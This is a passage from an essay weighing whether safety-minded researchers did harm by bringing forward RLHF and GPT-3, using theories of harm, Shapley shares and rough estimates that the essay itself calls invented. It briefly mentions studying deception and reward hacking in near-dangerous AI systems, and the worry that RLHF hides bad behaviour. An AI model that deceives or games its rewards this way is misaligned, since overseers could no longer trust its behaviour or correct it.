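The account has a problem with cases where someone else would have done the same thing. Suppose, to use Feit's example, that Bob breaks your kneecap, but that Peter would have broken it in the same way at the same time if Bob hadn't. You would have been no better off without Bob's attack, so on this account Bob didn't harm you. Peter didn't harm you either, since he did nothing. De Villiers-Botha (2017), in *Harm*, reports that Bradley considers the account the most plausible available but fatally flawed, partly because of cases like this. Bradley concluded that moral theory would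 do better without the notion of harm.

In research the replacement usually comes later, which makes the account easier to defend. If Peter would have broken your kneecap a month later, Bob deprived you of a month of walking. Similarly, if someone else would have made an advance six months later, the researcher who made it is responsible only for the effects of having it six months early.

### Harm that people do together

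Cases are harder when the replacement belongs to the same group. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither made him worse off, given what the other did. Parfit kept the comparative account but added that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. The group responsible is the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. If the group didn't have to be the smallest, he noted, it could include Fred Astaire, since the victim would also have lived if both gunmen and Astaire had acted differently.

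Feit developed this into a theory of plural harm, in which several events can harm someone together even if none does so alone. One version gives each harm a size, which suits delays. If earlier AI is harmful, then on the previous section's estimates for GPT-3, OpenAI's safety-motivated researchers did 70 days' worth of harm, DeepMind's did none on their own, and the two groups together did 105. DeepMind's researchers belong to the larger group because, without them, the figure for OpenAI's would have been higher.

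Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *Plural harm*, argue that such theories fail. In one of their cases, a man with a headache takes two painkillers when either would have cured him, and the combination gives him heartburn. He would have been better off taking only one, so each pill harmed him, but he would have been worse off taking neither. An earlier version of Feit's theory then implies that the two pills together both harmed him overall and benefited him overall, which can't be right. Two safety-minded AI companies could have the same structure if the world is better with both than with neither, but would be better still with only one, because there would be no rivalry between them. To assess the pair, one has to say whether the alternative is one company or none.

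Petersson (2018) raises a more basic doubt about plural harm. His example is a journal that rejects a paper if either of two reviewers objects, and he says both reviewers had just objected to his paper. As Carlson and colleagues explain, Petersson thinks plural harm conflicts with a main attraction of the comparative account, the idea that harming someone means making a difference to them for the worse.

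Parfit later gave up the appeal to groups. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), he argued that we can explain what is wrong in such cases by each person's act and what that person had reason to believe. If neither gunman knew about the other, each had every reason to think that his own shot would kill, and that is enough to blame both. *Overdetermination and Obligation* also rejects Parfit's original view, but focuses on what people intend. Researchers who sincerely meant to reduce the risks from AI would do well by that test.

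### "Someone else would have done it"

Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish version of a 1975 paper called "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", discusses a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else would take the job. Glover points out that a hired killer could say the same. Applied to AI research, the defence has four premises:

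1. Someone else would have done the work.
2. They would have done it at about the same time and in much the same way.
3. Work that makes little or no difference does no harm.
4. Researchers are responsible only for the difference that each of them makes individually.

Someone else would usually have done the work eventually, at least when several groups were already trying. But researchers tend to overestimate how close their rivals are. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a 2023 essay written partly in reply to Paul Christiano, adds that few people worked at the cutting edge of machine learning before ChatGPT and that they faced little market pressure. An idea that seemed obvious to one of them might therefore have gone unused for years. GPT-3 is the best example, since Google had the money and engineers to build it but didn't.

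The defence usually fails on its claim about timing. A critic told Christiano that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work on it must have been neutral. Christiano rejected this argument, even though it would have cleared him of doing harm. He answered that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that by the same reasoning scaling up language models would be neutral, because companies would have done it for ordinary commercial reasons. In his view, the main effect of most work in science and engineering is to bring things forward. The size of a replaceable contribution's effect therefore depends on how much sooner it made the advance happen, which could be a week or two years.

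The replacement may also do the work differently. Glover's scientist could turn down the job and look for more useful research, while the next candidate probably wouldn't. A public refusal might make weapons work a little less respectable. Glover also considers a scientist who takes the job intending to do it slowly, and warns that people find it hard to confine that much deception to one part of their lives. But sometimes the argument favours taking the job, because the replacement would be worse. For example, someone could reasonably prefer that RLHF was developed by the people most interested in how it fails.

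A speed-up too small to notice still counts. Glover asks us to imagine 100 armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. Later they develop scruples, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but all the villagers still go hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the noticeable harm to each villager. Like the loss of one bean, a three-day speed-up would go unnoticed, but a hundred people who each contribute one can bring an advance forward by most of a year.

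Some harms have a sharp threshold, as elections do. For example, a safety method might be ready a week before the system that needs it. Speeding up the system by three days would then change nothing, but speeding it up by eight days would be disastrous. Usually nobody knows where the threshold is. Parfit's answer is to multiply the size of the effect by its probability. He cites an estimate that one vote in a large, closely contested state has about a one in 100 million chance of deciding an American presidential election. He thought that, with 200 million Americans affected, this chance could easily be enough to justify voting.

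The remaining premise, that people are responsible only for their individual effects, is the most controversial. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* objects that if every alignment researcher reasoned this way, their separate accelerations would quickly add up. Their combined effect can even exceed the sum of the separate effects, as the figures for OpenAI and DeepMind show. Fairness may also matter. Glover thought that failing to vote was unlike failing to help push a car, because not voting doesn't make anyone else work harder. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of notes for an ethics course, replies that people who care about fairness think unfairness is bad whether or not it burdens anyone. If four laboratories have the same idea and three of them hold it back, the one that publishes gets the credit the others gave up, even if the idea would have leaked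 within a week.

Some people would refuse to take part no matter how little difference refusing made. Glover quotes Solzhenitsyn's line about letting the lie come into the world, but not through him. Glover admires people who live by that rule but thinks it can put keeping their own hands clean ahead of other people's welfare. He suggests judging the act by its consequences and the person by their character, and expects the two judgements to differ sometimes.

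### The same facts, three verdicts

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint result among the people who produced it. Imagine that they arrive one at a time, and credit each with whatever their arrival adds. Then average over every possible order:

Shapley share = average amount added, over all orders of arrival

OpenAI's and DeepMind's safety-motivated researchers jointly account for 105 days. OpenAI's group adds all 105 days if it is counted first and 70 if it is counted second, so its share is the average, 87.5 days. DeepMind's group adds 35 days if it is counted first and nothing if it is counted second, so its share is 17.5 days, which brings the total to 105.

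Suppose, for illustration, that each group's work also helped safety research enough to offset the harm from ten days of speed-up, and that neither benefit depended on the other group.

| Way of counting | OpenAI's researchers | DeepMind's researchers | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal effect | 60 days of harm | 10 days of benefit | 50 days of harm, if one adds the two |
| Shapley share | 77.5 days of harm | 7.5 days of harm | 85 days of harm |
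| Group effect | No separate figure | No separate figure | 85 days of harm |

Whether DeepMind's researchers did good or harm depends entirely on the method of assessment. Considered alone, they did some good, because OpenAI published first, so their work brought benefits without offsetting harm. By their Shapley share, they did slight harm, and as members of the combined group, they helped do a lot of harm.

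Shapley shares are a poor guide to action. In one of Parfit's cases, four people standing on a platform can save a hundred trapped miners. Four others are available, and you could instead save ten people elsewhere by yourself. If you join the four, all five of you are interchangeable, so each has a Shapley share of 20 lives. That is more than ten, so if you went by the shares you would join, and ten people would die even though the other four could have saved the miners without you. In another case, there are only four rescuers, including you, and all of them must take part. Each share is 25 lives, so if you went by the shares you would leave to save 50 people elsewhere, and the hundred would die. Parfit used these cases against the simpler idea that everyone gets an equal share of the total, but they work just as well against Shapley shares.

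The shares also depend on who is on the list. Suppose we add Google's main research group, and the delay would have been another 40 days longer if that group had been missing too. DeepMind's share then rises from 17.5 days to about 31, although its researchers did nothing different.

Researchers deciding what to do should therefore use the marginal effect, given their best guess about what others will do. A foundation that funds several safety teams, or a community that sets norms for its members, should use the group effect, because it can influence the whole group. Shapley shares are best for dividing credit or blame afterwards, when people can at least agree on whom to include.

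### What a day costs

To get from time to harm one needs a price:

harm = days of speed-up × cost per day − benefits

The harm from speeding up AI by a day comes mostly from losing a day of preparation. Suppose that another year of preparation would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people by one percentage point. A day of preparation then lowers it by 0.01 / 365, which saves about 220,000 lives on average. But getting advanced AI a day earlier would also save lives. About 170,000 people die every day from all causes, and if advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a day's speed-up would save 17,000 people. The net harm of a day's speed-up is then about 200,000 deaths on average.

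These numbers are invented, and small changes in them can reverse the answer. If the medical benefits stay the same, a speed-up is harmful only if a year of preparation lowers the risk by more than about 0.08 percentage points. Someone who thinks that the risk is tiny, or that preparation does nothing to reduce it, should welcome faster progress. Someone who also counts future generations would estimate a far greater harm. But if the loss is anywhere near 200,000 lives, it is a weak defence of a speed-up to say that it was only a few days.

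*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that speeding up progress early is especially harmful because progress compounds, so a small advance now makes dangerous systems arrive much sooner. A commenter objected that the "small" advance in the essay's graph equalled a third to a half of the time remaining. The mathematics doesn't support the argument either. Suppose that capability doubles every year and a discovery raises it by 10% at once. Without the discovery, the field would have taken log₂(1.1) years, or about 50 days, to make the same progress. The gap in capability keeps growing after that, but every later level still arrives about 50 days early, whether it was two years away or twenty.

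If a discovery puts the field one day ahead, the field stays one day ahead even when growth is faster than exponential, a case another commenter raised. This holds as long as the speed of progress depends only on the level already reached, because the discovery then moves the field along a path it was going to follow anyway. The gain can shrink if chips arrive on their own schedule, and it can grow if the discovery attracts money that would otherwise never have come.

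### Which days are lost

Christiano doesn't think bringing a ChatGPT-style awakening to AI forward by a week did major harm, and thinks it might even have been good. Very little work on reducing AI risk was done in any given week of 2018. He also expects most of the effective safety work to happen once researchers have nearly dangerous systems, because they can then study real examples of deception and reward hacking.

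Those two beliefs are consistent only if safety work grows in response to AI progress. Suppose 100 people worked on safety in 2018 and 5,000 will in the last year before AI becomes dangerous. If people join because they see impressive systems, a speed-up in 2018 makes them join earlier. The final period, when the field is large, lasts as long as before, and each day of speed-up removes 100 researcher-days from the period when the field is small. But if the field grows at a pace that doesn't depend on AI progress, because students take years to train and governments take years to write laws, each day of speed-up removes 5,000 researcher-days from the final year.

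Presumably some of the effort follows capability and some follows the calendar. If the split is 90% to 10%, each day of speed-up loses 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 5,000, or 590 researcher-days. That is nearly six times the loss if all of the effort follows capability, so Christiano's argument is quite sensitive to even a small amount of work that can't be hurried. ChatGPT did get governments to pay attention sooner, which supports him, but attention is probably the part of the effort that responds fastest to capability.

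The value of the last days also depends on how well people would use them. In December 2022 Christiano predicted that 5 to 50% of investment would go to alignment, depending on how severe the risks looked, and that even significant but subtle risks would lead developers to delay by three to six months. Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, expected 1 to 5% and doubted that funders could tell good alignment research from bad. If Alfour is right, extra research time is worth less, so a speed-up is less harmful. Someone pessimistic about the research can still want more time for regulation, or for people to go on living.

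### Does slower progress store up a faster jump?

An overhang is a gap between what AI systems can do and what people have got them to do. Christiano argues that avoiding RLHF would have created one, because people would have kept underestimating language models. Progress would have been slower at first, then more abrupt once they realised their mistake. Similarly, if companies had spent less on training, they could have increased spending more quickly later. He would rather the first systems able to transform society cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because at $1 billion someone could soon afford a run ten times as large.

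*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* replies that closing an overhang and discovering new capabilities are the same activity. Its example is step-by-step reasoning, which players of AI Dungeon discovered well before laboratories trained models to do it. The essay treats the time between the two as a useful delay and claims that it slowed progress drastically, though a commenter asked for evidence that the slowdown was drastic.

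Another commenter described the two extremes. If an overhang is the only thing keeping us from dangerous AI, closing it is plainly bad. Closing it is plainly good only if it would almost certainly have closed anyway and closing it early has no effect on later investment or research. ChatGPT doesn't meet the last condition, because a great deal of investment followed it. The overhang argument is stronger for a method that makes existing models more useful without leading anyone to spend more, but such methods are rare.

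The estimates for GPT-3 suggest roughly how abrupt later progress would have been. If GPT-3 had come out 15 months late, in August 2021, and 40% of that delay (six months) had lasted, a system like GPT-6 Astra would have arrived in March 2027 instead of September 2026. The field would have made the same progress in 67 months instead of 76, an average pace about 13% faster. That would be a real harm if institutions were already struggling to keep up, but it is hardly a sudden jump. The harm might have been greater if most of the catching up had happened in a single year.

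The four-month estimate already leaves out the days that catching up would have cancelled. To avoid counting that effect twice, anyone who then subtracts something for overhang should include only the damage from faster change.

### What safety research gained

Christiano's main case for RLHF is that researchers can't work productively on harder alignment problems until they have solved the easy ones. Few people would be interested in the subtle ways human feedback might fail if nobody had made it work. More ambitious schemes need the same techniques. In debate, for example, AI systems argue with each other while a person judges, and training them requires a model of the person's judgements. He thinks the work also taught safety researchers how to turn an idea into a working system.

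RLHF came about eight months sooner than it would have without safety-motivated researchers, but this brought later systems forward by only about 19 days. The early start was therefore worthwhile if its benefit to research on human feedback outweighed the harm of later systems arriving 19 days sooner. The balance was less favorable for GPT-3, which gave people access 15 months earlier but brought later systems forward by about 105 days.

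But Christiano also supplied the best evidence against this. He says most of the follow-up work went poorly with GPT-3 and seems to have started working only with later models. He had expected schemes such as debate to give interesting results on a mid-sized version of GPT-3, but his estimate of the model size needed was off by a factor of about 100. He concedes that researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that work with smaller models. If so, much of the eight-month head start had little value, though people still learned from building the system.

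Some critics doubt that there was any benefit, saying that RLHF hides bad behaviour without removing its cause and so gives companies a false sense of security. Christiano replies that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that companies would otherwise have hidden the same problems with cruder methods. He accepts that most of the benefits he claims aren't real if the whole approach of training on human evaluations can't work for advanced systems. He doesn't believe that's the case, but regards some of the main questions as open.

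### What people could have foreseen

Parfit's 1988 draft separates what turns out best from what a person has reason to do at the time. Suppose floodwater is rising and ten miners are together in either shaft A or shaft B, with equal chances. Closing the first gate saves all ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B. Closing the second does the reverse. Closing a third gate saves nine wherever they are. You should close the third, even though one of the others would certainly have saved all ten. In hindsight, your choice would be a mistake, but you would deserve no blame for it.

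By the same standard, one should judge the people who developed RLHF by what they could have known between 2017 and 2022. Oliver Habryka says he spent the last two of those years arguing that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models. As he remembers it, Christiano thought a large effect unlikely, because more people who cared about capabilities would have been working on RLHF if it were so valuable commercially. So the warning was available, but ChatGPT grew so quickly that even Habryka was surprised and raised his estimate of RLHF's impact by half.

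This doesn't excuse everyone who failed to predict ChatGPT, because people who are uncertain should still allow for bad outcomes. Someone who thought a method had a 95% chance of speeding up AI by three days and a 5% chance of speeding it up by a hundred should have expected a speed-up of about eight days (0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 100), five of which come from the unlikely outcome.

GPT-3's effects were easier to foresee than RLHF's. Some of Dario Amodei's colleagues doubted his plan for GPT-3, and the plan's supporters had good reason to expect that rivals would copy a successful demonstration. But they couldn't know how long those rivals would have taken without it, and the evidence on that is still poor.

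### Before publishing

A researcher with a new method can't calculate its harm to the nearest day. But some questions are worth answering, preferably in writing and before the paper is finished:

- Who else is working on this, and what is the evidence? A rumour that a rival is close is weak evidence, and so is the feeling that the idea is obvious.
- What would publication add? Colleagues already know the result and some will change jobs, so a paper may bring rivals forward by less than the work itself did. It may also matter more, if the main thing rivals lack is the knowledge that the method works.
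- Is anything else holding later systems back? If they are also waiting for chips or for another technique, most of the lead time will disappear.
- Which safety project will start sooner because of the paper, and can it succeed with the models that exist now?
- Could a smaller release give most of the benefit? Describing how a method fails, without the full training recipe, might be the equivalent of Parfit's third gate.

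*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* would require an overwhelming case for advancing capabilities, because money and prestige push people towards arguments for doing so. A commenter who had worked on alignment at DeepMind said the incentives there had felt quite different, with social pressure among safety researchers running against capabilities work. Both accounts could be right, since incentives may differ between workplaces. A sensible precaution is to show the argument for advancing capabilities to someone who gains nothing from publication.

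The researcher should also ask whether others would hold back too. If holding back alone would do no harm, Parfit advises doing it whenever there is any chance that enough others will do the same, since it might then help. If it would do harm, such as by delaying useful safety work, it could be worse than publishing, and the researcher needs to find out what the others plan to do. Jan Kulveit's group probably delayed nobody by keeping quiet about scratchpads, because the basic idea was already public. But it wasn't necessarily a bad decision, because writing up the idea would probably have done little for safety either.
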